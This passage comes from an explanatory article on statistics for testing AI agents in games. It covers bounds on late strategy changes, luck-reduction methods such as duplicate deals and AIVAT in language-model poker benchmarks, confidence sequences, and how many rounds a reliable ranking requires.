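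The same method works for late change. Suppose a tester believes there is a 50 percent chance that an agent will never switch. If it can switch, it has some constant chance p of doing so in each round, about which the tester assumes nothing. After T rounds without a switch, the probability of N more is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)^(T+N)] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − p)^T].

The table gives the lowest value this can take for any p.

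| Further rounds, compared with rounds already played | Lowest probability of no switch |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as many | 99.7% |
| One tenth as many | 97% |
| One fifth as many | 95% |
| The same number | 83% |
| Ten times as many | 60% |
| No limit | 50% |

Covering N rounds at 5 percent risk now takes about 5N rounds instead of 60N. Fewer rounds are enough because the tester starts with the belief that the agent may never switch, and the tester has to justify that belief by other means, such as knowledge of how the agent works. In the last row, the probability stays at the initial 50 percent no matter how many rounds the tester has seen, because p could be too small to show up in the run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a similar pattern in software. For a fixed record, confidence falls as the future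 period grows, down to the probability that the software has no faults.

The tester can extend the claim in stages, but each renewal covers only the next stage. After 1,000 unchanged rounds, the tester can approve 200 more at 5 percent risk, then 240, then 288. Thirteen such stages bring the total to about 10,700 rounds. The risks add up, so at round 1,000, the chance of a switch somewhere in the thirteen stages ahead can be as high as 40 percent.

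An update to the agent can also make earlier rounds a poor guide to later ones, because the earlier rounds then come from a different system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use evidence from before a change, for example by assuming the change was an improvement. But a new version of a language model may be better in general and still play a particular game worse, so a tester would need to check that assumption in the game itself.

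For most evaluations, a bounded claim is still more useful than an estimate of the long-run score, because it covers the rounds that people will play. A bounded claim is safest when a switch does little harm before the tester notices it. An agent that switches from cooperation to constant defection against tit-for-tat loses 196 points over the next 100 rounds, and the tester can then stop the run. In the business simulations described earlier, a single decision could bankrupt a company within days, so a tester who reviewed results once a month would have found out too late.

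## How can a tester get the same precision from fewer rounds?

Halving the standard error of an average score takes four times as many rounds, unless the tester can instead halve the standard deviation that luck causes in each round's score. Poker researchers have worked hard on reducing the effect of luck, because it is large compared with the differences in skill they want to measure.

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, up to five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet at each stage. A player wins the pot by holding the best cards at the end or by being the only one left after everyone else has folded (given up). Each deal is called a hand and counts as one round here. Results are usually reported in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues,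 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5.

### How much luck a poker score contains

Yue and colleagues, whose Trust Game was discussed earlier, also had six language models play poker together at 10 tables, with all six playing 500 hands at each table. The big blind was 100 chips, so results in chips per hand equal results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Average chips won per hand | Standard deviation across tables |
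|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 31.8 | 42.4 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 27.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.2 | 71.3 |

The top two are 3.9 chips apart. If their scores are independent, the difference between them at one table has a standard deviation of √(42.4² + 53.5²) = 68.3, so over 10 tables it has a standard error of 21.6. The 95 percent margin is then at least 42 chips, more than ten times the gap. Reducing the margin to 3.9 chips would take

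(1.96 × 68.3 / 3.9)² ≈ 1,200 tables,

or about 600,000 hands. The scores aren't really independent, because the models at a table win chips from one another. With a correlation of −0.2, which is what six equally variable players would have if their winnings always added up to zero, the count rises to about 1,400 tables.

With only ten tables, the data barely show that the leader makes money. Gemini's margin of error is about 30 chips, and Grok's is 38, which is more than its average winnings. How the models play is much easier to measure. GPT-5-mini folded 71.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-v3.2 folded 90.5 percent, with standard deviations across tables of less than 2 points, so a single table is enough to tell those two apart.

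Larger tests have the same difficulty. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. With the spread in the table above, 50,000 hands would still leave a margin of 13 chips on the difference between Gemini and Grok. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another poker test for language models, some models with fairly large early leads did not finish near the top. Evidence also builds up slowly in matches against people. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge loss by poker standards, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Its successor, Libratus, beat four top players over 120,000 hands, which took 20 days according to Communications of the ACM.

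Knockout tournaments leave even more to chance. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a three-day poker tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, in which the top eight models played one another in pairs. The result is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the number of hands per match. Suppose one model beats every opponent by an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and single-hand results have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, close to what Gemini's spread implies if hands are independent.

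| Hands per match | Chance that the better model wins a match | Chance that it wins three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 84% |

With 1,000 hands per match, a professional-sized advantage hardly raises a player's chance of winning the tournament above the 12.5 percent that each of eight equal players would have. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that Kaggle ranked the models in its earlier chess event using a separate series of more than a hundred matches between every pair, rather than the knockout results.

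### Replaying the same deals

The simplest way to remove luck is to play each deal twice with the seats swapped. Suppose that in a toy version of poker, one player gets a strong card and the other a weak one, and the agent under test always wins 12 chips with the strong card and loses 8 with the weak one. Its long-run score is 2 chips per hand and its standard deviation is 10, so a margin of error of 1 chip takes 384 hands. If the tester replays each deal with the cards exchanged, every pair of hands gives 12 − 8 = 4 chips, or 2 per hand, so two hands are enough.

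In real poker, luck may not cancel completely between the two hands, because a player may fold a hand that its opponent would have played to the end, and then the later cards matter in only one of them. If the two results have a correlation of ρ, which is negative when good luck in one hand means bad luck in the other, the tester needs 1 + ρ times as many hands as with independent deals, so a correlation of −0.5 halves the number.

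Softmax uses duplicate pairs in a poker test for language models, dealing both hands from the same shuffled deck and moving each player halfway round the table between hands. With two players, this swaps their cards. With six, each player gets its own cards and those of the player opposite over the two hands, so a player can still be lucky twice. Only a full rotation through all six seats would give everyone the same cards. The agents must play the second hand without any record of the first, which would reveal an opponent's cards. With language models, the tester can start a new conversation for each hand.

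Shared random numbers apply the same idea to comparisons between two agents. The tester gives both agents the same sequence of chance events. Suppose agent A always shows heads in matching pennies, agent B shows heads 90 percent of the time, and each plays separately against a fair random player. With separate coin flips, the difference between their payoffs has a variance of 2, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes 768 rounds per agent. If both agents face the same list of flips, their payoffs differ only in the 10 percent of rounds in which B shows tails. The variance then falls to 0.4, and the estimate takes 154 rounds per agent.

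Shared random numbers make the estimated difference between two agents' scores more precise, but not the estimate of either agent's own score. They also work less well when the opponent responds to earlier moves, because the two runs soon diverge and the same random number then applies to different situations.

### Subtracting estimated luck

A third approach is to estimate how lucky the agent was and subtract that from its result. Before the test, the tester assigns an estimated value V to every possible outcome of a chance event, such as each card that might come next. Once the event has happened, the adjusted payoff is

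adjusted payoff = payoff − [V(actual outcome) − average of V over all possible outcomes],

with each outcome in the average weighted by its probability. The part in square brackets is the estimated luck. It averages zero over many hands for any choice of V, so subtracting it doesn't bias the score. Better estimates only make the result less noisy.

In the toy game, the agent again wins 12 with the strong card and loses 8 with the weak one, and each card is equally likely. In the second row of the table, the tester values the strong card at 6 and the weak one at −4. These values average 1, so the estimated luck is 5 with the strong card and −5 with the weak one. The adjusted payoffs are 12 − 5 = 7 and −8 + 5 = −3.

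| Estimated values (strong, weak) | Adjusted payoffs | Average | Standard deviation | Hands for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12, −8 | 2 | 10 | 384 |
| 6, −4 | 7, −3 | 2 | 5 | 96 |
| 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −4, 6 | 17, −13 | 2 | 15 | 864 |

The average is 2 in every row, even the last, where the tester has the values of the two cards the wrong way round. Estimates that bad mean the test needs more rounds, but they don't bias the result. The method only works, however, if the tester uses the right probabilities and fixes the values before seeing the outcome. A tester who adjusted V afterwards to fit the results could produce almost any score.

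AIVAT, which Neil Burch and colleagues published in 2016, extends this to whole hands of poker. It corrects for the cards and for the moves of any player whose probabilities the tester knows, which usually means the tester's own program. It can also average over all the private cards this program might have held, given how it played, instead of using only the cards it did hold. AIVAT can't correct for random choices by the agent under test, because the tester doesn't know their probabilities.

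Testers can use the same idea in simpler games. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a player who cooperated half the time needed about 1,420 rounds for a margin of 0.1 against an opponent who did the same. If the tester controls the opponent, it can replace each payoff with the average payoff for the player's move, which is 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The long-run score is still 2.25, but the standard deviation drops from 1.92 to 0.75, and 216 rounds are enough. If the opponent responds to earlier moves, the estimated values would also have to include each chance event's effect on later rounds.

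These methods reduce only sampling error. A luck-adjusted average over early rounds has the same start-up bias as an ordinary average, and neither can detect a change in later rounds.

### What 5,000 hands can show with luck removed

Provost and colleagues had language models and four simple agents each play 5,000 hands of two-player poker against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone). The program doesn't adapt to its opponent, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, so the hands can be treated as independent. The test uses AIVAT, which Provost and colleagues say cuts the standard deviation to a third. The same precision then takes a ninth as many hands, which they round to a tenth.

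The effect on individual scores can be large. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, finished 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands ahead. Averaging over the cards its opponent might have held lowers this to 5.52. The model also had good luck worth 9.59 from its cards and 13.77 from its opponent's moves, which leaves

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84.

So although the model won chips from one of the strongest poker programs in the world, it would probably lose to it in the long run. Scores in the table are in big blinds per 100 hands.

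| Model | Cost of 5,000 hands | Score from chips won | Luck-adjusted score, 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | $1,041 | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | $1,915 | 29.1 | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | $288 | −22.2 | −18.2 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $323 | 20.9 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $142 | −12.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $177 | −44.7 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
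| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $72 | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $123 | −24.7 | −39.2 ± 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $59 | −53.2 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | $612 | −85.7 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | $34 | −58.7 | −60.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $15 | −159.1 | −107.9 ± 17.8 |
| GPT-4 | $403 | −173.1 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $3 | −190.2 | −189.7 ± 29.9 |

Some of these margins are about twice as wide as those in the benchmark's main results, which give 95 percent margins for most agents but single standard errors for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. This inconsistency makes the leaders look more clearly separated than they are. The model with the best adjusted score comes sixth by chips won, and the top five adjusted scores are too close together to rank.

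The adjustment saves time and money. The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest setting took 636 hours, more than 26 days. Without the adjustment, the same precision would take about 45,000 hands and cost roughly $17,000.

#### Why a stable agent can have a noisy score

The four simple agents show where the remaining noise comes from.

| Agent | Luck-adjusted score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | −64.6 | 3.3 |
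| Always goes all-in | −380.6 | 4.3 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 | 26.2 |
| Plays at random | −284.9 | 30.0 |

The agent that always checks or calls matches every bet and never raises. It is stable, but its margin is almost as wide as the random agent's. Nearly all the noise comes from the cards and from GTO Wizard AI, which chooses some of its moves at random. The agent would need about 315,000 hands to reach the always-folding agent's margin of 3.3. In the earlier examples with two stable agents, scores had no sampling error because the game and the opponent also involved no chance.

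The always-folding agent has a precise score because it can hardly ever lose more than one big blind in a hand. The all-in agent's low margin is more surprising because it bets 200 big blinds at a time. Its margin is probably low because it makes its only decision at the start. After that, the opponent calls or folds with known probabilities, and the tester can calculate the value of the remaining cards exactly, so AIVAT can remove most of the luck. An agent that calls every bet stays in through several stages of betting, where the value estimates are probably less accurate.

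#### The company behind the benchmark

Everyone who wrote the benchmark works for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools built around the program that beat every model. The company therefore gains from a test that makes its program look strong, and it also supplies the value estimates used to adjust the scores. Poor estimates wouldn't bias the scores, but errors in the probabilities could.

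The published results allow a rough check of whether the adjustment is unbiased. If it is, the differences between the scores from chips won and the adjusted scores should average out, because luck raises some scores and lowers others. Across all 19 agents in the detailed results, the score from chips won is 1.7 lower than the adjusted score on average, with a standard error of about 6. This gives no sign of bias, although the check could miss a bias of several big blinds.

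A precise score against this program also does little to predict how a model would do against others. Provost and colleagues point out that the language models play too predictably, and that an opponent who adapted could exploit this. Their program doesn't adapt, so results against it miss that weakness, as results against a single strong program did in rock-paper-scissors.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

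A tester can also save rounds by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. With ordinary margins of error, this produces too many wrong answers, just as repeated checks for a late change produced too many false alarms. The risk of a false alarm in that example was 19 percent with ten evenly spaced checks. It rises to 32 percent with fifty, and a tester who never stops checking will eventually get one.

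Early stopping also exaggerates scores. Suppose a fair random player plays matching pennies, and the tester stops after one round if the player wins and after two if it loses the first. Half of the tests end with an average of 1. A quarter end with a loss and a win, for an average of 0, and a quarter end with two losses, for an average of −1. The expected result is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25,

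although the long-run score is zero. In the poker test by Yue and colleagues, a tester who stopped after 10 tables because one of the top two looked significantly better would have to be looking at a gap of at least 42 chips per hand, even if the two models were equally good.

A confidence sequence lets the tester check the results after any round and stop for any reason without losing the stated confidence. It gives an interval after every round, and at 95 percent confidence there is a 95 percent chance that *all* the intervals contain the true score, however long play continues.

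The betting test described earlier can produce such a sequence. In that test, the tester bet against one value, a win rate of 50 percent, and rejected it if a stake of 1 ever grew to 20. To produce the sequence, the tester bets against every possible score at once, with a separate stake of 1 for each. After each round, the interval contains the scores whose stakes have never reached 20. The stake against the true score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the true score has at least a 95 percent chance of being in every interval.

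One version, which builds on work by the statistician Herbert Robbins, has a simple formula. For independent payoffs between −1 and 1, the margin after T rounds is

√[ 2(T + m)/T² × ln(20 × √((T + m)/m)) ].

The tester chooses the constant m before the test, and m = 100 suits runs of around a thousand rounds. The table compares this with the ordinary margin for a fair random player in matching pennies.

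| Rounds | Margin if the tester looks only once | Margin that holds at every round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

A margin of 0.1 takes about 920 rounds instead of 384, but the tester can stop early when an agent's score is far from the value of interest. If an agent wins 78 percent of its rounds, its long-run score is 0.56, and the interval will typically exclude zero after about 60 rounds. A test fixed at 384 rounds would be more than six times as long.

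This formula uses only the range of the payoffs, so it suits poker poorly. In the GTO Wizard test, a player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand, although most hands involve far less. Even for a single look at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, which also relies on the range, would require about 118 million hands for a margin of 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The normal approximation, with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, requires about 154,000. A poker tester therefore needs a confidence sequence that estimates the variance from the results during play. When rounds depend on one another, the tester can treat each separate run as a single observation.

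### Ranking agents instead of scoring them

Many testers only want to know which agent is better. This can take far fewer or far more rounds than measuring each score precisely, depending on the gap between the agents.

In the GTO Wizard results, GPT-5.3 at its highest setting is about 120 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of GPT-4. With the same spread of results, roughly 240 hands each would be enough to separate them, so most of the 5,000 hands were unnecessary for that purpose. The same model is only 1.8 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of GPT-5.4. If that is the true gap, confirming it would take about 136,000 hands each and cost around $80,000.

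*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) proves a guarantee of this kind for groups of agents. Its ranking method needs to know only which of two choices earns more in each comparison, and the number of games required grows in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest payoff gap in any comparison. For two agents that can each take either seat in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the formula gives the following numbers of games at 95 percent confidence.

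| Smallest gap | Games for each combination of agents and seats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 185 |
| 0.1 | 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 461,000 |

The tester seldom knows the smallest gap in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also propose a method that adapts as results come in. It keeps a confidence interval for every average payoff. When the two intervals in a comparison no longer overlap, it treats that comparison as settled and uses the remaining games for the unsettled ones. Applied to the GTO Wizard test, a method like this would stop testing GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Nano early and give most of the hands to the top five models. It would save proportionally less money than hands, because two of those five were the most expensive models to run.

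Comparing many agents also creates more chances for error. Six models form 15 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5 percent risk of error, at least one mistake in the ranking is quite likely. To keep the total risk to 5 percent, a tester can allow only a third of a percent per pair, which takes a little over twice as many rounds.

If two agents are exactly equal, no number of rounds will settle their order, and a method that runs until their intervals separate may never stop. The tester can avoid this by deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose this difference is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, the win rate of a strong professional. Playing about 18,000 hands each would reduce the margin on the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 to 5 and cost around $10,000. If the measured difference were then close to zero, the tester could report a tie.
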